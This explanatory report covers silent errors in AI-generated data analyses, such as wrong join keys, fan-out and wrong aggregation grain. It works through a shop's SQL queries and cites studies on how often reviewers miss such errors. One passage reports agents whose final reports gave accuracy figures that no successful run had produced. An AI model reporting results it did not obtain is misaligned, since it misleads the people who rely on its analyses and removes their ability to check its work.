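# Which errors in AI-generated data analyses human reviewers miss most often

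## What a reviewer of an AI-generated analysis has to judge

In an AI-generated analysis, a user asks a question about data in everyday language, such as how many customers ordered more than once last year. A language model writes a program or database query to answer it, runs the code, and describes the result in a few sentences, often with a table or chart. Assistants such as ChatGPT do this for files that users upload, and some companies give their staff similar tools for databases of sales, payments and customer records. The reviewer is the person who then decides whether to accept the answer, and may be a trained analyst or a marketing manager who has never written code.

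Visible errors, such as a crash, a warning, an empty table or a negative customer age, need no searching. With a silent error, the code runs and returns a wrong result that looks normal. *Fail Loudly* (Yan, Deng and colleagues, 2026) found that silent errors made up about 70% of the failed runs of one agent, a model that plans and carries out several steps on its own. Determining which silent errors reviewers miss most often first requires defining what a reviewer is looking at and what counts as a miss.

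### From a question to a number

Turning a question into code requires choices that the question doesn't specify. Yan and colleagues list four: which data to use, which part of it, what each field means, and how to define the statistic. An analyst who does the work by hand makes these choices one at a time while looking at the data, but someone who types a question may not realise that any choices were needed.

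In *How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?*, Gu, Shang and colleagues (2023) describe a seller who asks how many items bought in November were returned. The seller wants the number of different products, which is two, but the assistant adds up units and answers five. Both are reasonable readings of "items", and five is a plausible number. In *Interactive Evaluation of Language Models for Data Analysis*, Dutta, Gupta and colleagues (2025) give the example of a question about whether the ratings of low-budget horror films depend on their budgets. The question doesn't define "low-budget". With a cut-off of 1,000,000 dollars, the correlation is −0.1259, and a different cut-off gives a different correlation.

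According to *Inside OpenAI's in-house data agent* (Xu, Suresh and Tang, 2026), the data agent that OpenAI built for its own employees asks a clarifying question when a request is unclear. If nobody replies, it uses a default, such as the last seven or 30 days when a question about growth has no dates.

Then the code runs, often more than once. The OpenAI agent tries again when an intermediate result looks wrong, for example when a query returns no rows. Virk and Liu (2025), in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, had their model rewrite its code until it ran without an error. Retrying removes some of the mistakes that any reviewer would have caught, but it doesn't fix code that runs without an error and answers a different question from the one asked.

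The model writes its explanation last, as separate text about the code, so the two can disagree. *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents* (Dutta and Moharir, 2026) describes an explanation that says trial accounts are excluded from the calculation, while the query still counts them. A reviewer who checks only the explanation against her question will miss this error.

Even a correct number is weak evidence of a correct computation. Dutta and Moharir gave Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, 100 questions from BIRD, a public set of database questions with reference queries. When the model wrote its queries directly, 20 answers were right, but 11 of those came from queries that failed a check comparing their operations with those of a reference query. The check may have wrongly failed a few queries that used a different but valid method, and 20 answers is a small sample. Still, a flawed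 query can give the right answer. If it should exclude trial accounts but doesn't, for example, the omission has no effect until the table contains one. The reviewer therefore has to judge whether the computation fits the question.

### A shop with a thousand orders

Take a small shop that keeps its records in a database. A database stores data in tables, where each row describes one thing and each column holds one fact about it. The shop has a table of orders, of which these are four rows:

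| order_id | customer_id | order_date | status | amount (euros) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5001 | 17 | 2025-03-04 | completed | 40 |
| 5002 | 203 | 2025-03-04 | completed | 62 |
| 5003 | 203 | 2025-03-09 | cancelled | 55 |
| 5004 | 388 | 2025-03-11 | completed | 900 |

A second table describes the customers:

| customer_id | type |
|---|---|
| 17 | retail |
| 203 | retail |
| 388 | wholesale |

The owner asks for the average value of a completed order from retail customers in 2025. There were 1,000 such orders, worth 50,000 euros, so the correct answer is 50 euros. The orders came from 400 customers. Of these, 300 placed one order of 40 euros each, for a total of 12,000 euros. The other 100 placed seven orders each, for a total of 700 orders worth 38,000 euros.

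A correct query in SQL, the standard language for questioning databases, could look like this:

```sql
SELECT AVG(orders.amount)
FROM orders
JOIN customers ON orders.customer_id = customers.customer_id
WHERE orders.status = 'completed'
  AND customers.type = 'retail'
  AND orders.order_date BETWEEN '2025-01-01' AND '2025-12-31'
```

The orders table has no column for customer type, so the query has to get it from the customers table. It does this with a join, which combines rows from two tables under a rule for which rows belong together, as *Joins Between Tables* from the database system PostgreSQL explains. Here the customer numbers must be equal, so `customer_id` is the join key, the column the database uses to match rows. After the join, order 5001 has the label "retail" and order 5004 has the label "wholesale".

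The three conditions after `WHERE` are filters, which determine which rows stay. The first drops order 5003, which the customer cancelled, and the second drops the wholesale order of 900 euros. `AVG` then aggregates the remaining rows. PostgreSQL's *Aggregate Functions* defines an aggregate function as one that computes a single result from many rows. Counts, sums and averages are the most common.

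PostgreSQL's *Table Expressions* describes a query as a pipeline in which each step transforms the table produced by the previous one. The average is therefore calculated from whatever rows are left after the join and the filters. If the join has duplicated some rows or a filter has let in too many, `AVG` still runs and returns a number in euros.

Two more terms concern meaning, and neither corresponds to a single line of the query. The grain of a table is what one row stands for. Kimball Group, a consultancy known for its database design methods, treats the choice of grain as the pivotal step in designing a table of measurements. Its examples include one line on a shop receipt and one transaction on an insurance policy. People also make mistakes with grain, and failing to state it at the outset is by far the most common error in the thousands of student designs that Kimball Group describes.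 In the shop's orders table one row is an order, and in its customers table one row is a customer. The shop might also keep a table of order lines, with one row for each product in an order. The owner asked about the value of an order, so the average has to be taken over 1,000 orders. An average over 400 customers is a different quantity, and the difference is considerable because a quarter of the customers placed 70% of the orders.

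The population is the set of people, events or things that the question is about, here the completed orders of retail customers in 2025. The code usually selects the population with filters, but a filter can work as written and still not match the question. For example, the date filter above selects the wrong orders if the owner thinks of 2025 as the year of delivery.

The shop is invented, but its vocabulary is close to that of real systems. *GROUND* (2026), a paper on company data tools, describes a model that was asked "What was service revenue last month?" without being given the firm's own definitions. Its query ran but left out the conditions that the repair order be closed and the customer be a retail customer, along with several others. This is an omission, an error in which a step is missing rather than wrong. When asked for a monthly count of repair orders, the model counted the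 lines within the orders, which is an error of grain.

### What reaches the reviewer's screen

Tools differ considerably in how much of an analysis they show the reviewer. In Virk and Liu's study, marketing and sales professionals saw only a written account of the methods and results, with the code hidden. According to Databricks' guide *Use a Genie space to explore business data*, the company's commercial chat tool shows a summary, the names of the source tables, the applied filters and a table of results. Users can click "Show code" to see the query and expand another section to see how the tool interpreted the question. OpenAI's agent also provides a summary of its assumptions and links to the underlying results. Gu and colleagues built an interface that offered nearly everything, including an explanation, code, comments, the original data and the intermediate tables, which users could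 sort and filter, but it also hid the code until the user asked for it.

Which errors the shop's owner can catch depends on what she is shown. If she sees only the figure of 50 euros, she can compare it with her own sense of what people spend. A written explanation lets her check that it mentions retail customers and completed orders, but she has to trust that the code matches it. A list of applied filters is more direct, but it won't include a filter the model left out, so she has to notice that it is missing. If she can read SQL, she can check each condition, and if she has the data, she can count the rows. Many users can't make these checks, and Dutta and Moharir point out that the person who uses the answer often cannot reconstruct the query.

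A miss rate depends on the error, what the reviewer is shown, and who the reviewer is. Virk and Liu excluded mistakes that exist only in the code, since nobody could have found them in the text. They also corrected the model's explanations by hand where they didn't match the code. Their participants had better explanations than ordinary users can count on, so the study measured misses under favourable conditions.

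### Noticing, locating and repairing

Suppose the model omits the retail condition and the wholesale orders push the average well above 50 euros. The owner notices the error if she feels that the figure is too high. She locates it if she finds that the query has no condition on the type of customer, and repairs it by adding the condition, running the query again and getting 50 euros. *SQLucid* (2024), which presents an interface for querying databases in plain language, similarly divides the user's work into understanding the query, identifying errors and correcting them.

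Studies differ in how far along this path they test reviewers. Gu and colleagues asked participants whether the assistant's answer was correct and, if not, what was wrong with it. In the recordings, they separately marked when a participant noticed a possible problem and when that participant confirmed or rejected it. Virk and Liu asked participants to list shortcomings but not to fix them. In *Natural Language Interfaces for Databases*, Ipeirotis and Zheng (2025) gave people who knew SQL a generated query they could edit, then graded the final answer.

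A reviewer may give a wrong final answer because she never saw the error, because she saw it but couldn't fix it, or because she fixed it and introduced another. In an earlier study by Ning and colleagues, which Ipeirotis and Zheng review, repairing a query through a dialogue with the system often introduced new errors. Counting failed repairs as missed errors therefore tends to overstate how many errors people fail to notice. The exception is when a reviewer rewrites a query from scratch and removes an error she never saw.

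A bare verdict of "correct" or "incorrect" has the opposite weakness, because it can count as a success even when the reviewer missed the error. The owner might reject a faulty analysis because she objects to its date range, which is correct, and never notice the missing retail condition. Asking for reasons, as Gu and colleagues did, guards against this. Including analyses without errors also helps, because a reviewer who rejects everything will get those wrong. Two of their ten main tasks contained no error.

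The miss rate in the strict sense concerns noticing. It is the share of errors of one type that reviewers fail to notice:

$$\text{miss rate} = \frac{\text{errors of the type that reviewers fail to notice}}{\text{all errors of the type that reviewers had in front of them}}$$

### Two readings of "missed most often"

The phrase can mean the type of error with the highest miss rate. It can also mean the type that gets past reviewers in the greatest numbers, which depends on how often the model makes the error in the first place:

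$$\text{errors getting through} = \text{errors made} \times \text{miss rate}$$

The error type that reviewers miss at the highest rate can differ from the type that gets through most often. In an invented example, a model makes 20 wrong-grain errors and reviewers miss half of them, so ten get through. It makes only four wrong-join errors and reviewers miss 90% of those, so on average 3.6 get through. Wrong joins are harder to spot, but wrong-grain errors put more bad figures in the company's reports. Someone who trains reviewers will care most about the miss rate, while a manager who wants fewer wrong numbers next month should look at how many errors of each type get through.

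Some types of error are so much more common than others that frequency affects which ones reviewers miss most often. *Schema-Aware Localisation (SAL)* (2026), a paper on a system that writes queries for Oracle databases, classifies 174 queries that ran but returned the wrong result. It estimates that 60–70% had an aggregation error (the wrong grouping or grain), 15–20% had a faulty join, and 15–20% had a missing or inverted filter. Aggregation errors were thus three to nearly five times as common as join errors. Reviewers would miss equal numbers of the two only if their miss rate for join errors were three to five times as high as their miss rate for aggregation errors. Since no miss rate can exceed 100%, they would have to miss a third or less of the aggregation errors.

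These shares are rough and come from one system. In the audit by Yan and colleagues, who used different categories, the most common silent error was a wrong scope or selection of data. They compared DS-STAR, an existing agent, with their own system, RADAR, which checks operations against the data as it works. Errors in transforming the data, which include faulty combinations of tables, affected 12.4% of the answers DS-STAR delivered and 3.7% of those RADAR delivered. Errors of scope or selection differed much less, at 17.6% and 15.6%. If a company switched between these systems, a different mix of errors would get past its reviewers, even if they kept missing the same share of each type.

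## Crashes, empty results and impossible numbers

Visible errors show themselves through five common signs, and the shop owner's question about the average retail order could produce any of them:

| Sign | How it could arise in the shop | What the owner sees |
|---|---|---|
| Exception | The query asks for `amuont` instead of `amount` | An error message and no number |
| Warning | Code using NumPy, a Python library for numerical work, averages an empty list of orders | A warning next to "nan", which stands for "not a number" |
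| Empty table | A query that lists orders asks for the status "complete", but the table has "completed" | Column headings with no rows below them |
| Missing value | A query that averages orders has the same wrong filter | A blank or "null" instead of a number |
| Impossible number | The code reads amounts in cents as if they were euros | 5,000 euros instead of 50 |

An exception is an error that stops the program. For example, if a query refers to a column called `amuont` that doesn't exist, the database returns an error message and no result. The program keeps running after a warning, and a tool that displays only the final answer may omit the warning message.

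The filter `status = 'complete'` is valid SQL, so the database runs it and finds no matching rows. Yan and colleagues give a similar example, in which a query filters for "United States" but the column contains only "USA" and "Canada". The result the owner sees depends on her question. In SQL, the average of no rows is null, a marker for a missing value, but the count of no rows is zero. If she had asked how many orders customers cancelled, and the model had misspelt that status, the answer would be 0, which she might well believe.

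A negative number of customers is impossible in any business, but an average order of 5,000 euros is impossible here only because the shop took 50,000 euros from 1,000 orders. At that average, it would have taken five million.

### Why few crashes reach a reviewer

When an agent's code crashes, the agent sends the failed code and the error message back to the model, which writes a new version for the agent to run. This repeats until the code runs without crashing or the agent reaches its limit on attempts.

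Having the model try again works well for crashes because the error message usually points to the fault. *SERL-SQL* (2026) describes a query that refers to a column that doesn't exist, and another that uses `order` as a table name without quotation marks, although SQL reserves that word for sorting. Both stop with an error. A third query leaves out a condition that excludes missing values. It runs but returns too many rows, and nothing in its output would prompt the model to try again.

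*An Iterative LangGraph Agent for Text-to-SQL* (2026) measured both effects in an agent that answers questions about Chicago's crime database. Its repair loop fixed all 160 queries that failed on the first attempt. The agents still got four to six questions wrong per run in every set-up, mostly because the model had interpreted an ambiguous question differently or used different logic. The loop didn't correct these errors because the queries passed every validation step.

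Crashes have also become rarer in first drafts. In a simpler agent from the same paper, adding explicit rules to the model's instructions raised the share of valid queries from 67.1% to 99.0%. In pilot experiments for *ErrorLLM* (Hong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), only 3% of incorrect queries raised an execution warning. Those were single database queries, and a longer analysis has more steps that can fail.

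Suppose that 15 of 100 first drafts crash and another 10 run but give a wrong result. The repair loop gets all 15 to run, and 12 of them then give the right answer. This cuts the number of failures from 25 to 13, but the remaining ones are harder for the reviewer to spot because none of them crashes.

Liu, Song and colleagues (2025) found in *DataSage* that 95.17% of the code from an existing agent, AgentPoirot, ran without errors. The share was 99.50% for their own system, which can revise its code up to five times. They use this share as a proxy for correctness, but it can overstate correctness because code with a wrong filter counts as a success if it runs.

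The loop is hard to extend to silent errors. *EXPO-SQL* (2026) explains that when a query runs but returns a wrong result, nothing directly shows which clause caused the error. Comparing the result with the correct one doesn't identify the clause either, because the final table combines the effects of every clause. The paper's method runs the query clause by clause to find where the difference appears. This helps when training a model, where the correct result is available, but a deployed agent has no correct result to compare with.

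Asking a model to look for mistakes when there is no error message can introduce errors. According to Hong and colleagues, models told to correct a query that is already correct tend to change it anyway, and so turn right answers into wrong ones.

Repair can also turn a crash into a silent error. Suppose the model forgets the join and filters the orders table on customer type. The query crashes because that table has no such column. The quickest repair is to delete the condition. The query then runs, but the average includes wholesale orders such as the one for 900 euros. Yan and colleagues guard against this in their system, RADAR, by instructing the model to preserve the purpose of the analysis and by rejecting repaired queries that use different data sources. The source check wouldn't catch the deleted condition, because the repaired query still reads the orders table.

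### The audit of DS-STAR

The September 2026 audit by Yan and colleagues gives the most detailed count of what an agent delivers after checking its own work. They audited DS-STAR, an agent that examines the available files, writes a plan and repeatedly verifies its work. They ran it on 1,054 tasks from three public test sets: 104 from KramaBench, on mixed collections of files; 500 from DA-Code, on data preparation, machine learning and exploration; and 450 from DABStep, on financial data.

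DS-STAR scored zero on 580 of these tasks, 405 of them (69.8%) because of silent errors.

The share of delivered answers that are silently wrong is the more useful figure for a reviewer. DS-STAR delivered no answer in 84 tasks. Of the 970 answers it did deliver, 405 (41.8%) were silently wrong.

Yan and colleagues gave each silent error one primary category, so an answer with both a wrong filter and a faulty join appears only once. Errors of scope or selection affected 17.6% of delivered answers, and transformation errors affected 12.4%. These two categories, which include wrong filters, wrong populations and faulty joins, account for more than 70% of the silent errors. Wrong calculations, wrong outputs, and fabricated or unsupported data affected another 11.8% of delivered answers, or about 115. The audit gives no separate rate for errors of grain because they could count as either transformation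 or calculation errors.

Most DABStep tasks are hard, so the 41.8% does not apply to everyday questions. DS-STAR got only 22.8% of the hard tasks right, against 86.1% of the easy ones, so simple questions should produce fewer silent errors. However, the audit covered only runs that scored zero and therefore left out partly wrong answers that earned some credit.

The comparison with RADAR suggests that as agents improve, reviewers would see fewer wrong answers, but a smaller share of the failures would be obvious. Tasks with no delivered answer fell 71%, from 84 with DS-STAR to 24 with RADAR, while silent errors fell 29%, from 405 to 289. DS-STAR produced about five silent errors for every missing answer, and RADAR produced twelve.

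### Other counts of agents' mistakes

A query that runs without an error can still produce a result that looks wrong. *DRL* (2026), a paper on company databases, took a random sample of 50 queries by GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, that ran but failed an automatic comparison with the correct result. Ten weren't real errors. Of the other 40, 17 returned extra or missing columns, and six left out the sorting or the limit in a request for the top few rows. Both mistakes can change the shape of the table, and a user who asked for the ten best products may notice a list of thousands. The remaining 17 were harder to see:

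- six used the wrong table
- five used a plausible but wrong column
- three used a join that dropped rows with a count of zero
- two had the wrong grouping
- one followed a hierarchy to the wrong depth

So the 97% in the pilot by Hong and colleagues is best read as an upper limit on the share of errors that are silent, because it includes queries whose results would look odd to the person who asked.

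*PV-SQL* (2026) separates misreadings of the database or the question from errors in constructing the query, such as leaving out a condition that the question states. In failed queries from six models on BIRD, the public question set, construction errors made up 33.9%. A language model assigned the labels and was right in 88 of the 100 cases that the researchers checked by hand.

Mistakes can also carry over from one question to the next. *LongDS-Bench* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on conversations averaging 33 requests, where later requests build on earlier results. In a sample of 3,207 wrong answers, between 52% and 69%, depending on the model, came from losing track of the earlier analysis. The largest group were correct steps that used a wrong result from earlier in the conversation. In the shop, the model might wrongly include wholesalers in a list of retail customers.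 If it correctly computes an average from that list ten questions later, an owner who checks only the latest query will find nothing wrong.

*DSAEval* (2026) offers some evidence that crashes have not become rare. It tested 13 models on 641 data science problems. In a manual inspection of failed runs that focused on image and text tasks, the most frequent problem was code that kept crashing. Models called functions that didn't exist, then made small edits that didn't fix the cause. Across all 8,308 runs that fell short of full marks, the faults AI judges reported most often were incomplete answers (52.1% of runs), poor interpretation of results or charts (41.8%) and misunderstanding of the data (39.2%). One run could have several faults.

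These breakdowns can't be averaged, because one is a count of operations in a query, another is a count of causes, and a third allows several faults per run. But those for questions about tables and databases all show that code that fails to run is a minor source of wrong answers. This doesn't hold for work with images and text.

### Hard cases

Some errors are easy to see in an intermediate result but not in the final conclusion. Liu and colleagues describe a case in which AgentPoirot had to evaluate how a summer marketing campaign affected sales. It joined a sales table to a marketing table by date. The sales table stored dates as text, such as "2023-07-01", and the marketing table stored them in a special date format. The agent didn't convert one to the other, so no rows matched and the join returned an empty table. The agent then concluded that the campaign had "no impact".

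The empty table is a visible error, since anyone who saw it would know that the analysis had no data to compare. The conclusion drawn from it is a silent error, because many campaigns really do have no effect. A reviewer sees the empty table only if the tool shows intermediate tables. An agent can't treat every empty result as a failure because, as Yan and colleagues note, an empty result can be valid. For example, the shop's owner might ask for wholesale orders cancelled in March when there were none.

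One task in the DS-STAR audit asked for two top-five rankings side by side, which should give five rows. An agent merged them without a rule for matching the entries, which paired every entry in one ranking with every entry in the other and produced 25 rows. Yan and colleagues treat this as a silent error because the merge succeeded and the table was well formed. I expect most people who asked for two top fives would notice 25 rows.

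However, if the agent had then summed a column, the output would have shown a single total, five times too large, instead of the rows.

Whether a number looks impossible depends on who is reading it. The shop's owner rejects an average order of 5,000 euros at once. A new bookkeeper who hasn't learned what the shop sells might accept it, since the figure would be ordinary for a furniture dealer. An order of −55 euros, on the other hand, looks like a fault to the bookkeeper, but the owner knows that her system records refunds as negative amounts. The same error can be visible to one reviewer and silent to another. Experiments that test reviewers on unfamiliar data will therefore tend to overstate how silent errors are to people who know the business.

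The written answer can also hide a fault that the code made obvious. *DSAEval* describes agents whose code failed but whose final reports still gave specific accuracy figures and settings that no successful run had produced. The error message is in the log, but the reader of the report sees a normal-looking number. The Chicago crime agent has a milder version of this problem, because the model that writes the answer receives only the first ten rows of the result. If the correct table has 50 rows, the summary may be wrong even though the query is right, and a reviewer who checks only the SQL won't find the mistake.

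## Wrong join keys and wrong aggregation grain

The shop's correct query returns 50 euros because each order finds exactly one customer and counts once in the average. Three small changes to the query break this, and each gives a different wrong answer:

| Version of the query | What it averages | Total (euros) | Average (euros) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1,000 orders | 50,000 | 50.00 |
| Matches customers by email | 850 orders | 39,500 | 46.47 |
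| Also joins the parcels table | 1,200 rows, 200 of them repeats | 66,000 | 55.00 |
| Averages each customer's average | 400 customers | 50,000 | 43.57 |

The total is what the same version would give the owner for the year's sales. Matching by email loses rows. Joining the parcels table repeats rows, which is called fan-out. Averaging over customers uses the wrong grain. None of these averages would look strange in a shop where orders cost about 50 euros.

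### How a join matches rows

The shop's parcel table has one row for each parcel it sends. Order 5001, worth 40 euros, went out in one parcel. Order 5002, worth 62 euros, needed two. The customer cancelled order 5003, worth 55 euros, so it has no parcel.

| parcel_id | order_id |
|---|---|
| 9001 | 5001 |
| 9002 | 5002 |
| 9003 | 5002 |

Suppose a query joins these three orders to the parcels with `orders JOIN parcels ON orders.order_id = parcels.order_id`. It returns one row for each parcel that matches an order. Order 5001 has one matching parcel, so it appears once. Order 5002 has two, so it appears twice, each time with the full 62 euros. Order 5003 has none, so it is left out of the result.

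| order_id | amount | parcel_id |
|---|---|---|
| 5001 | 40 | 9001 |
| 5002 | 62 | 9002 |
| 5002 | 62 | 9003 |

The join dropped one of the three orders and duplicated another, so the result still has three rows, but the amounts add up to 164 euros instead of 157. Anyone who compared only the number of rows would find nothing wrong.

A plain `JOIN` is an inner join, which drops rows without a match. A `LEFT JOIN` would keep order 5003 and leave its parcel number empty, but it would still repeat order 5002.

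In general, if order $i$ is worth $a_i$ euros and has $n_i$ matches in the other table, an inner join gives

$$\text{total} = \sum_i n_i a_i \qquad\qquad \text{average} = \frac{\sum_i n_i a_i}{\sum_i n_i}$$

The query is safe when every $n_i$ is 1. It drops orders with $n_i = 0$ and duplicates orders with $n_i$ of 2 or more (fan-out).

### Lost rows

Suppose the checkout saves the email address that a customer types with each order, and the customers table also has an email column. A model could match on that column instead of the customer number. The filters stay the same, so only these lines differ:

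```sql
-- Right
FROM orders
JOIN customers ON orders.customer_id = customers.customer_id

-- Wrong
FROM orders
JOIN customers ON orders.email = customers.email
```

The wrong condition reads naturally, since an email address usually identifies a person. But 150 of the 1,000 orders carry an address that isn't in the customers table, perhaps because the customer mistyped it or has changed it since. Those orders averaged 70 euros, or 10,500 euros together. The query averages the rest:

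$$\frac{50{,}000 - 10{,}500}{1{,}000 - 150} = \frac{39{,}500}{850} \approx 46.47$$

The total is 21% too low, but the average is only 7% too low. The average is off only because the lost orders were more expensive than the others. If they had averaged 50 euros, the query would have returned exactly 50 euros even with 15% of the orders missing.

Someone who reads SQL can see that the query joins on email and ask why it doesn't use the customer number. She can't tell from the code how many orders the join loses, if any, because that depends on the addresses in the two tables. The method in Karayannidis's *Grain Theory* (2026) has the same limit. It uses only the design of the tables to work out whether a series of steps changes what a row stands for. It can predict repeated rows, but it can only flag joins that might lose rows.

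This error is visible in the row count, which is 850 instead of 1,000. `AVG` doesn't show that count, so to catch it the owner would need a tool that does and a rough idea of how many retail orders she had.

Changing `JOIN` to `LEFT JOIN` would not fix this query. The join would keep the 150 orders but leave their customer type empty. The filter `customers.type = 'retail'` would then remove them, because an empty value isn't "retail", and the average would still be 46.47 euros. A reviewer could see `LEFT JOIN` and wrongly conclude that the query kept every order.

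Yan and colleagues document a partial loss of this kind, in which an agent's inner join succeeded but dropped one year of data. On the same task, their own system kept a record of the agent's data inspection, which revealed the missing year and led to a repair. A join that loses one year is easier for a reviewer to miss than the failed join in Liu and colleagues' marketing example, because it produces a table that looks full instead of an empty one.

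Agents may not look for bad keys unless someone warns them. For *Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?*, Ma, Shankar and colleagues (2026) interviewed six companies building data agents and found that identifiers written differently in different systems were a recurring difficulty. They built this difficulty into a test of 104 questions. In the test's data on US government contracts, they swapped similar-looking characters in the contract numbers, such as the digit 0 and the letter O. Each such character had about a 10% chance of being swapped, independently in each of two tables. At that rate, one such character agrees in both tables 82% of the time ($0.9^2 + 0.1^2$), and a number containing five of them agrees about 37% of the time. With the swaps alone, a simple join would therefore still return many of the rows, but not all of them.

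The agents investigated at length when they had a hint about the damaged keys. Ma and colleagues report that without it, the agents never discovered the damage and returned wrong answers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 made about 54 tool calls per run with the hint and 39 without it, and Gemini 3.1 Pro made 49 and 23. Yet the hint didn't reliably improve the scores on this dataset, so repairing damaged keys is evidently harder than finding out that they are damaged. Claude was right in 34% of runs with the hint and 40% without it, and Gemini in 40% and 42%. Only GPT-5.5 did clearly better with the hint, at 50% against 38%.

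### Matches with the wrong partner

A join on the wrong key can also match every row to the wrong one. *EcoTable* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a factory table with internal part numbers and a vendor table with the supplier's own part numbers. A language model may treat the two columns as equivalent because their names are similar and both contain values such as "PN-8832", but the part numbers come from unrelated systems.

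The shop could have this problem if its delivery company also numbered customers from 1 upwards. A query that matched the shop's customer 17 to the delivery company's customer 17 would attach a different person's address to each order. Each of the 1,000 orders could still match exactly one delivery record, so the row count and total sales would be correct, but an average by city would be wrong. The person most likely to notice is someone who knows where the two sets of customer numbers come from, which the query doesn't show.

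Wang and colleagues examined 100 errors by hand. Depending on the model, 45% to 68% of the wrong judgements about whether two columns could be joined came from misreading what the data meant. The rest came from a lack of outside knowledge. For example, a model might fail to match the code 541511 with "Computer Programming", although the two refer to the same thing.

### Fan-out

Now suppose the model keeps the correct customer key but wants to make sure that the shop really sent each completed order. It adds the parcels table:

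```sql
-- Wrong
SELECT AVG(orders.amount)
FROM orders
JOIN customers ON orders.customer_id = customers.customer_id
JOIN parcels ON orders.order_id = parcels.order_id
WHERE ...   -- the same three filters

-- Right
SELECT AVG(orders.amount)
FROM orders
JOIN customers ON orders.customer_id = customers.customer_id
WHERE ...   -- the same three filters
  AND EXISTS (SELECT 1 FROM parcels
              WHERE parcels.order_id = orders.order_id)
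```

`EXISTS` checks only whether an order has a parcel, so it counts each order once, while the join returns a row for every parcel. All 1,000 orders have at least one parcel, but 200 of the larger ones, averaging 80 euros, shipped in two parcels, so the join counts their 16,000 euros twice. The total rises from 50,000 to 66,000 euros, the number of rows from 1,000 to 1,200, and the average from 50 to 55 euros.

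Both join keys in this query are correct, so a reviewer who checks that each condition matches the right columns will approve it. The problem is that one of the joined tables adds only extra rows to the calculation. To recognise this, the reviewer has to know that one order can have several parcels. An analyst who has never seen the warehouse may not know that, and the staff who pack the boxes may not be able to read SQL.

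Some attempts to remove the repeats introduce further errors. `SUM(DISTINCT orders.amount)` adds each different amount once, although it is easy to misread as adding each order once. The 300 orders of 40 euros from one-time customers would contribute 40 euros to the total instead of 12,000.

### Why an average hides the repeats

The total in this example is 32% too high, but the average is only 10% too high, because each repeated order increases both the total and the number of rows it is divided by.

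Let $p$ be the share of orders that appear twice, and $r$ their average value divided by the average value of all orders. Fan-out multiplies the total by $1 + pr$ and the row count by $1 + p$, so it multiplies the average by

$$\frac{1 + pr}{1 + p}$$

With 200 orders out of 1,000, $p$ is 0.2. Orders of 80 euros against an overall average of 50 make $r$ equal to 1.6, which gives $1.32 / 1.2 = 1.10$. Other values for the repeated orders give very different errors:

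| Average value of the 200 repeated orders | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|
| 20 euros | 54,000 (8% too high) | 45 (10% too low) |
| 50 euros | 60,000 (20% too high) | 50 (correct) |
| 80 euros | 66,000 (32% too high) | 55 (10% too high) |

The average is still correct if the repeated orders are typical or if every row repeats equally often. Merging the two top-five rankings would have produced 25 rows with each entry appearing five times, so the average of either list's figures would still have been correct. The system that Yan and colleagues built rejected the faulty merge before it ran, and the agent then paired the entries by rank.

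An owner who knows that her bank account received about 50,000 euros has a good chance of rejecting a total of 66,000 euros, but she has no similar figure to check an average of 55 euros against.

Ratios behave like averages as long as the numerator and denominator both come from the repeated rows. If the query divides by the number of distinct orders instead, the result carries the full error in the total, since 66,000 divided by 1,000 is 66 euros. A model that corrects only the count for repeats would move the answer from 55 to 66, which is further from the truth but makes the error easier to notice.

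A share can also be badly wrong when a join repeats one group's rows more than another's. In an example from *Aggregation Consistency Errors in Semantic Layers and How to Avoid Them* (2023), a table of users contains equal numbers of women and men. After a join of three tables, women have six times as many rows as men, so a query that counts rows would return 86% women instead of 50%. Averages and shares stay roughly correct after fan-out only when the repeated rows resemble the rest.

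### Repeats that test data doesn't show

Karayannidis describes a harder case, in which joining two tables repeats rows from both. One table records revenue by customer, sales channel and date, and the other records units sold by customer, product and date. To report revenue and units together, the query joins the tables on customer and date, then sums both columns.

If a customer used two channels and bought three products on the same day, the join pairs each of the two channel rows with each of the three product rows, producing six rows. Summing them triples that customer's revenue and doubles the units. The report still has the intended one row per customer and date because the query combines the six rows into one.

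If the customer used one channel and bought one product, the join produces one row and both figures are right. A small test dataset with only such customers won't reveal the error. Karayannidis also argues that even a careful reviewer wouldn't catch it, since the code does what its author intended. That claim is less certain, because he supports his theory with machine-checked proofs and database tests, which don't measure how reviewers perform. A reviewer who knows that one table is split by channel and the other by product can see that the join condition includes neither. His argument is stronger for the systems he has in mind, where hundreds or thousands of such steps build on one another.

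Fan-out inflates counts as well as totals, and people make the mistake too. Xu, Lin and Ma (2026), in *Text-to-SQL Models Make Choices Without Saying So*, examined questions and reference queries from the BIRD benchmark. One question is how many accounts in North Bohemia have made a transaction with a particular partner bank. The reference query joins accounts to transactions and counts the rows, which gives 2,260. Counting each account once gives 55. Another question is how many banned cards in a trading game have a white border. The reference query counts 258 rows, but there are only 89 such cards. All four models in the study answered 89, which BIRD marks as wrong.

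Published counts of models' join errors need some caution because they may include errors in the benchmark. In *ELT-Bench-Verified*, Zanoli, Giovannini and colleagues (2026) checked 660 columns where an agent's output disagreed with a benchmark's reference values. They attributed 33% of the disagreements to the benchmark's vague instructions, rigid scoring or wrong reference values.

### The wrong grain

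The last faulty version of the shop's query has the right joins and the right rows. It first calculates an average for each customer, then averages those 400 figures:

```sql
-- Right
SELECT AVG(orders.amount)
FROM orders JOIN customers ...

-- Wrong
SELECT AVG(customer_average)
FROM (
  SELECT orders.customer_id,
         AVG(orders.amount) AS customer_average
  FROM orders JOIN customers ...
  GROUP BY orders.customer_id
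) AS per_customer
```

The 300 one-time customers average 40 euros, and the 100 repeat customers average 54.29 euros per order (38,000/700). The query gives each customer the same weight:

$$\frac{300 \times 40 + 100 \times 54.29}{400} \approx 43.57$$

One-time customers placed 30% of the orders but have 75% of the weight in this calculation, which pulls the answer down by 13%.

This error differs from fan-out, which counts the same order more than once and so makes totals wrong. Here the query counts each order once, and the customers' spending still adds up to 50,000 euros. The average is wrong because the query averages over customers, while the owner asked about orders.

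In the code, the error appears as an average taken inside another average, with a `GROUP BY` between them. The same query would give a sensible answer, 43.57 euros, if the owner had asked how much her typical customer spends per order, so a reviewer has to compare the query with the wording of the question. The row count of 400 may not help much, because it is the correct number of customers and the owner may recognise it.

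A reviewer could catch the error if the written explanation made clear that every customer counts equally, but a phrase such as "average order value across customers" fits both calculations. Some grain errors are easier to spot from the result. If the query had averaged each customer's total spending, it would have returned 125 euros, and an owner who knows most orders cost far less would probably object.

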